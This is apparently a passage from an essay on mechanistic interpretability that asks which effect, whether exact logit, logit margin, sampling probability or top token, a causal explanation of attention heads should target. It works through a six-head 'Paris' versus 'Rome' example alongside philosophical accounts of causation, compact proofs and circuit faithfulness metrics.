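Strevens reaches a similar view in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a full causal account from which the explanandum, the thing we want to explain, follows. He then removes details, or makes them less precise, for as long as the explanandum still follows. Whatever he can't remove made a difference. To explain why a window broke, we can replace the ball's exact weight with a rough minimum, but to explain exactly how it broke, we have to keep the exact weight. Which factors made a difference therefore depends on how precisely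 we specify the explanandum.

An explanation of the exact logit must include all six heads. An explanation of the top token can leave out H5, since "Paris" wins whether H5 adds 0.1 or nothing. It must mention H4 and the rest of the network, because they opposed "Paris", but it only needs to say that they lowered the margin by no more than 2.3. Given that limit, "Paris" follows from any two of H1, H2 and H3, so there are three equally good short accounts. Strevens counts a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in at least one such account, so H1, H2 and H3 all made a difference and H5 didn't.

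Wrong explanations can also easily match the top token, which is a weakness of using it as the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. H1 alone is enough to keep "Paris" on top, so an account that mentions only H1 would be behaviourally faithful, although in the actual run H1 needed help from H2 or H3.

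### The case for graded effects

A logit, a margin and a probability can all change by degrees, so they show partial contributions that the top token hides. Heimersheim and Nanda add that an all-or-nothing measure can also make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, if that contributor happens to push the model over the threshold.

An experiment on GPT-2 medium illustrates the problem by comparing several measures across the layers for a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and didn't reflect any of the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the margin appeared as a sudden jump in probability. A researcher would therefore credit layer 15 if they looked only at the rank, but layer 17 if they looked only at the probability.

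Woodward's idea of specificity, which he based partly on Lewis's account of influence, also supports choosing graded effects. He compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what we hear, but the dial gives us much finer control because its many positions correspond to different stations. H1 controls the margin like a dial, since any change in H1's contribution changes the margin by the same amount. Its control over the top token is more like a switch, because the top token changes only when H1's contribution falls below −1.3.

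However, Woodward uses specificity to compare causes, not to decide what counts as a cause, and he doesn't deny that switches are causes. Like influence, specificity does little to distinguish H1 from H5.

The best argument for graded effects may be that many models don't decode greedily. When a model samples, a change in the logits changes each token's chance of appearing, even if the top token stays the same. The size of this change depends on the temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits as they are, and lower temperatures make the top token more likely. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens, the chance of "Rome" would be as follows.

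| Heads removed | Margin of Paris over Rome | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.3 | 3.6% | 0.14% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| H5 | 3.2 | 3.9% | 0.17% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| H1 | 1.3 | 21% | 6.9% | 0.15% | 0% |
| H1 and H2 | −0.7 | 67% | 80% | 97% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, removing H1 increases the expected number of "Rome" outputs in a thousand samples from about 36 to about 214. As the temperature falls towards zero, the effect of removing H1 disappears, while removing H1 and H2 together becomes certain to change the output. The case for the top token therefore depends on how people use the model. If they sample from it at ordinary temperatures, the margin affects what they read.

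We still need a threshold when the model samples its output. In 1986, Lewis extended his theory to chancy events by proposing, roughly, that a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. Removing H1 lowers the chance of "Paris" from 96 to 79 percent, and we have to decide whether that makes it much less likely.

Graded measures can also make an intervention look helpful when it only damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this in experiments that start from an altered prompt, on which the model strongly favours the wrong answer. Damage tends to make the model's output less certain, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and improves the margin. They suggest also looking at the two logits separately.

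### Choosing by purpose

Heimersheim and Nanda let the choice of effect depend on the experiment's purpose. In exploratory work, a researcher doesn't yet know which components matter, so she changes them one at a time across the whole network. In confirmatory work, she has a hypothesis about which components form the circuit. She changes many components at once, such as everything outside the circuit, and checks whether the model can still do the task.

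They recommend continuous measures for exploration but accept discrete ones, such as accuracy, for confirmation. They think the choice matters less for confirmation because all the measures should lead to the same conclusion about whether the researcher has found the circuit.

The measures can disagree, as the six heads show. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that H1 is the whole circuit and tests this by removing the other five heads. "Paris" still wins by 7.2 to 7, so she confirms the hypothesis if she looks at the top token. But the margin has fallen from 3.3 to 0.2, so she rejects it if she looks at the margin. The two tests check different claims, so she has to say which one she made. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and trusting the margin most where they disagree.

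Our interests decide which effect we ask about, but they don't decide what causes it. The owner of the broken window and an engineer who asks about the exact force of the impact will get different answers, but either could check the other's answer and find it correct. Similarly, once a researcher has named the top token as the effect and said that removing a head means setting it to zero, her interests don't affect whether removing H1 and H2 makes "Rome" win.

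This reply works for facts about dependence, but it doesn't settle which of those facts should be called causal, because the definitions still give different results for redundant heads. To specify the facts about dependence fully, the researcher also has to state what replaced the removed output and, for a margin, which token was the rival, as well as naming the effect.

A researcher also has to name the range of inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a small model in which two variables are equal on every input under consideration, but only one of them causes the output. A simplified causal model that names the wrong variable can still pass a standard formal test. The mistake shows up only on inputs where the two variables differ. One commenter suggested that such explanations should state the condition under which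 they hold, in this case that the two variables are equal. That seems right. Choosing a narrow set of inputs doesn't make the wrong variable a cause, but it can keep the researcher from noticing the error.

### Explaining a token without explaining its logit

A researcher can explain why a token ranked first without knowing any logit exactly. Suppose she understands what H1, H2, H3 and the rest of the network do. Together they put "Paris" ahead of "Rome" by 3.7. All she knows about H4, H5 and H6 is that each can lower this lead by at most 1, so "Paris" still wins by at least 0.7. To explain the exact logit, she would also need to know that H4 opposed "Paris" and that H5 added 0.1.

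If she understood only H1, H2 and the rest of the network, she could account for a lead of 2.2, which the other four heads could lower by as much as 4. She therefore couldn't conclude that "Paris" wins. Understanding H3 helps her, even though removing H3 alone wouldn't have changed the top token. Because "Paris" has more support than it needs, removing any one head doesn't change the top token, and she can leave some heads unexplained.

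Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this kind of reasoning into formal proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model, where accuracy is the share of inputs for which the right number has the highest logit. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the mechanism, but it takes a lot of computation. A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to reduce the computation needed for a guarantee.

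The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and copies what it attends to into the output. When it attends fully to one number, that number's logit is about 22 above the others on average. The model also has a direct path from the last input number to the output, which contributes around 2.5 to the logits. An explanation of the exact logits would have to include that path, but a proof that the model is accurate only has to show that the path is too weak to change which number has the highest logit.

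Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, rather than setting them to zero or an average. They call this a pessimal ablation. If the right number still has the highest logit, it will also have the highest logit in the original model, whatever those parts do there.

One of their shortcuts depends on checking only which number gets the highest logit. They prove that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on inputs that mix those numbers. They can then check far fewer inputs, without computing the logits for the rest. Other proofs reduce the computation further by using more of the mechanism.

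| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the mechanism as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models' true accuracy is the same in every row, so the guaranteed accuracy falls only because the proofs assume the worst case. The reduction in computation grows quickly with input length. When the task is to find the largest of twenty numbers, running the model on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the second method guaranteed at least 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

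An appendix to the same paper shows why it would be harder to prove things about a graded effect such as log-loss, which depends on how probable the model makes the right answer. The first two proofs would extend to log-loss easily, because they already calculate the gaps between logits and then check only their signs. The shorter proofs save work by counting the model as wrong whenever the second-largest number is too close to the largest. Each time, this adds one input to the count of errors when measuring accuracy, but a proof about log-loss would also need a limit on how badly wrong the model could be.

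Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, make the comparison with the margin explicit. They studied small networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. For each input, it then calculates a lower limit on the idealised margin and an upper limit on the error, which is how far the real logits could differ from the idealised ones in the wrong direction. Since

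real margin ≥ idealised margin − error

the real network must be right whenever the idealised margin is larger than the error.

Wu and colleagues tested two explanations on 100 networks. Using their own, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, but almost nothing for about half. This took roughly a third of the time needed to run every input. Using an earlier explanation by other researchers, they could guarantee nothing for any network, because the possible errors were larger than the explanation's idealised margins, which were above zero. Ablation-like experiments had seemed to support the earlier explanation, but they also seemed to support it when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that it could not fit.

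A good guarantee is much stronger evidence than a successful ablation. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the worst-case assumptions may be too pessimistic. But many of the networks for which the proposed explanation failed turned out, on inspection, to work differently from what it described.

An explanation should be short as well as accurate, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because they test for both accuracy and simplicity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same standard to an earlier account of how a small network adds numbers, which described one layer by listing its output for every input and so was no shorter than what it described. A list of 46,080 contributions to a logit is also no shorter than the computation it describes.

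Nobody has yet produced a useful proof of this kind for a whole language model. Worst-case errors build up across the steps of a proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the possible error in the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest settling for a guarantee about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

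*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activations at many layers with one shared set of features. The proof sets a limit on the distance between the network's output and the right one, which is a graded effect:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. The limit was informative for single MLP layers in a small language model but not for the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models.

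Compact proofs also don't identify the causes of a single output. For one prompt, running the model already proves that "Paris" is the top token. A proof that uses H1, H2 and H3 shows that they were enough to put "Paris" on top despite the rest of the model, but not which of them were necessary. It does show that a top token can be fully explained without explaining the exact logits.

### What researchers choose in practice

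Researchers who look for circuits now mostly use the margin. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, uses the gap between the logits of the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered prompt. It follows Zhang and Nanda's advice in this choice, and notes that "the metric defines the task", as the altered prompt does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition between such methods, uses the same measures.

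These measures start from a circuit's faithfulness, which compares its margin with those of the full model and of an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit's margin − empty margin) / (full margin − empty margin)

We can calculate this for the six heads. The empty circuit has only the rest of the network and a margin of −1.8.

| Heads kept | Margin of Paris over Rome | Faithfulness | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
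| none | −1.8 | 0 | Rome |
| H3 | −0.3 | 0.29 | Rome |
| H1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | Paris |
| H1 and H2 | 2.2 | 0.78 | Paris |
| H1, H2 and H3 | 3.7 | 1.08 | Paris |
| H1, H2, H3 and H4 | 3.2 | 0.98 | Paris |
| all six | 3.3 | 1 | Paris |

The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes and combines the results into two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. Leaving out H4 raises faithfulness to 1.08, which is an improvement by the first score but an error by the second, because the circuit then favours "Paris" more strongly than the model does. The first score suits a researcher who wants to find the components that support the answer, and the second suits one who wants to reproduce the margin.

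*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to the second score because a method that correctly identifies strong opposing components will include them in small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and makes the method look worse. The objection is fair if the aim is to find every component that affects the margin, since H4 is one of them.

Neither score measures whether a circuit outputs the right token. In the table, "Paris" is the top token whenever faithfulness is above about 0.35, but that threshold varies with the prompt's margins.

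Other researchers compare whole outputs. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) allows either a difference in task scores or KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL divergence for comparing full outputs, but point out that it also picks up variation that may not interest us. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model, at a given size, that best approximates the model's full output. As with Oskin's small sufficient sets, a few components, mostly from early layers, were enough to reproduce a coarser effect, in this case the most probable tokens.

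Naming the effect isn't enough to make scores comparable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers measure faithfulness often change the results significantly.

The effect that an attribution graph explains is less clear. The graph shows how features inside the model contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute. Building a graph starts from a logit that the researcher selects, as *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* explains. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partly revealing how a model arrived at a particular output, which suggests that the effect is a token.

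This difference can matter under the default settings. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation for the open-source tool, gives a default limit of ten output tokens and a threshold of 95 percent for their total probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 96 percent, it passes the threshold alone, so the graph omits "Rome". A researcher could see what raised the logit for "Paris", and H6 would look like the most important head. She would have to change the settings to see that H6 raised the logit for "Rome" just as much.

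### Four claims about the six heads

Claims about a model's components often don't say which effect they explain, and whether they are true can depend on which effect is meant. In the table below, any change in a logit or margin counts as a change in the effect. The named heads count as necessary if removing all of them would have changed the effect.

When the effect is the top token, whether "H1 caused the output" is true depends on the definition of causation. It is false under simple dependence but true under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions. "H5 contributed" is undefined because a token isn't a sum that can be divided among the heads. If the claim means that H5 would have changed the top token with some combination of the other heads removed, it is false. The last claim is true for the top token only in the sense that removing both H1 and H2 would have changed it, since the top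 token would still have been "Paris" with either one removed alone.

| Claim | Exact logit of "Paris" | Margin over "Rome" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "H1 caused the output" | True: 11.3 without it | True: 1.3 without it | Undefined: depends on the definition of causation |
| "H5 contributed" | True: it added 0.1 | True: it added 0.1 | Undefined: a token has no shares |
| "H1 was necessary" | True: 11.3 without it | True: 1.3 without it | False: still "Paris" without it |
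| "H1 and H2 together were necessary" | True: 9.3 without them | True: −0.7 without them | True: "Rome" without them |
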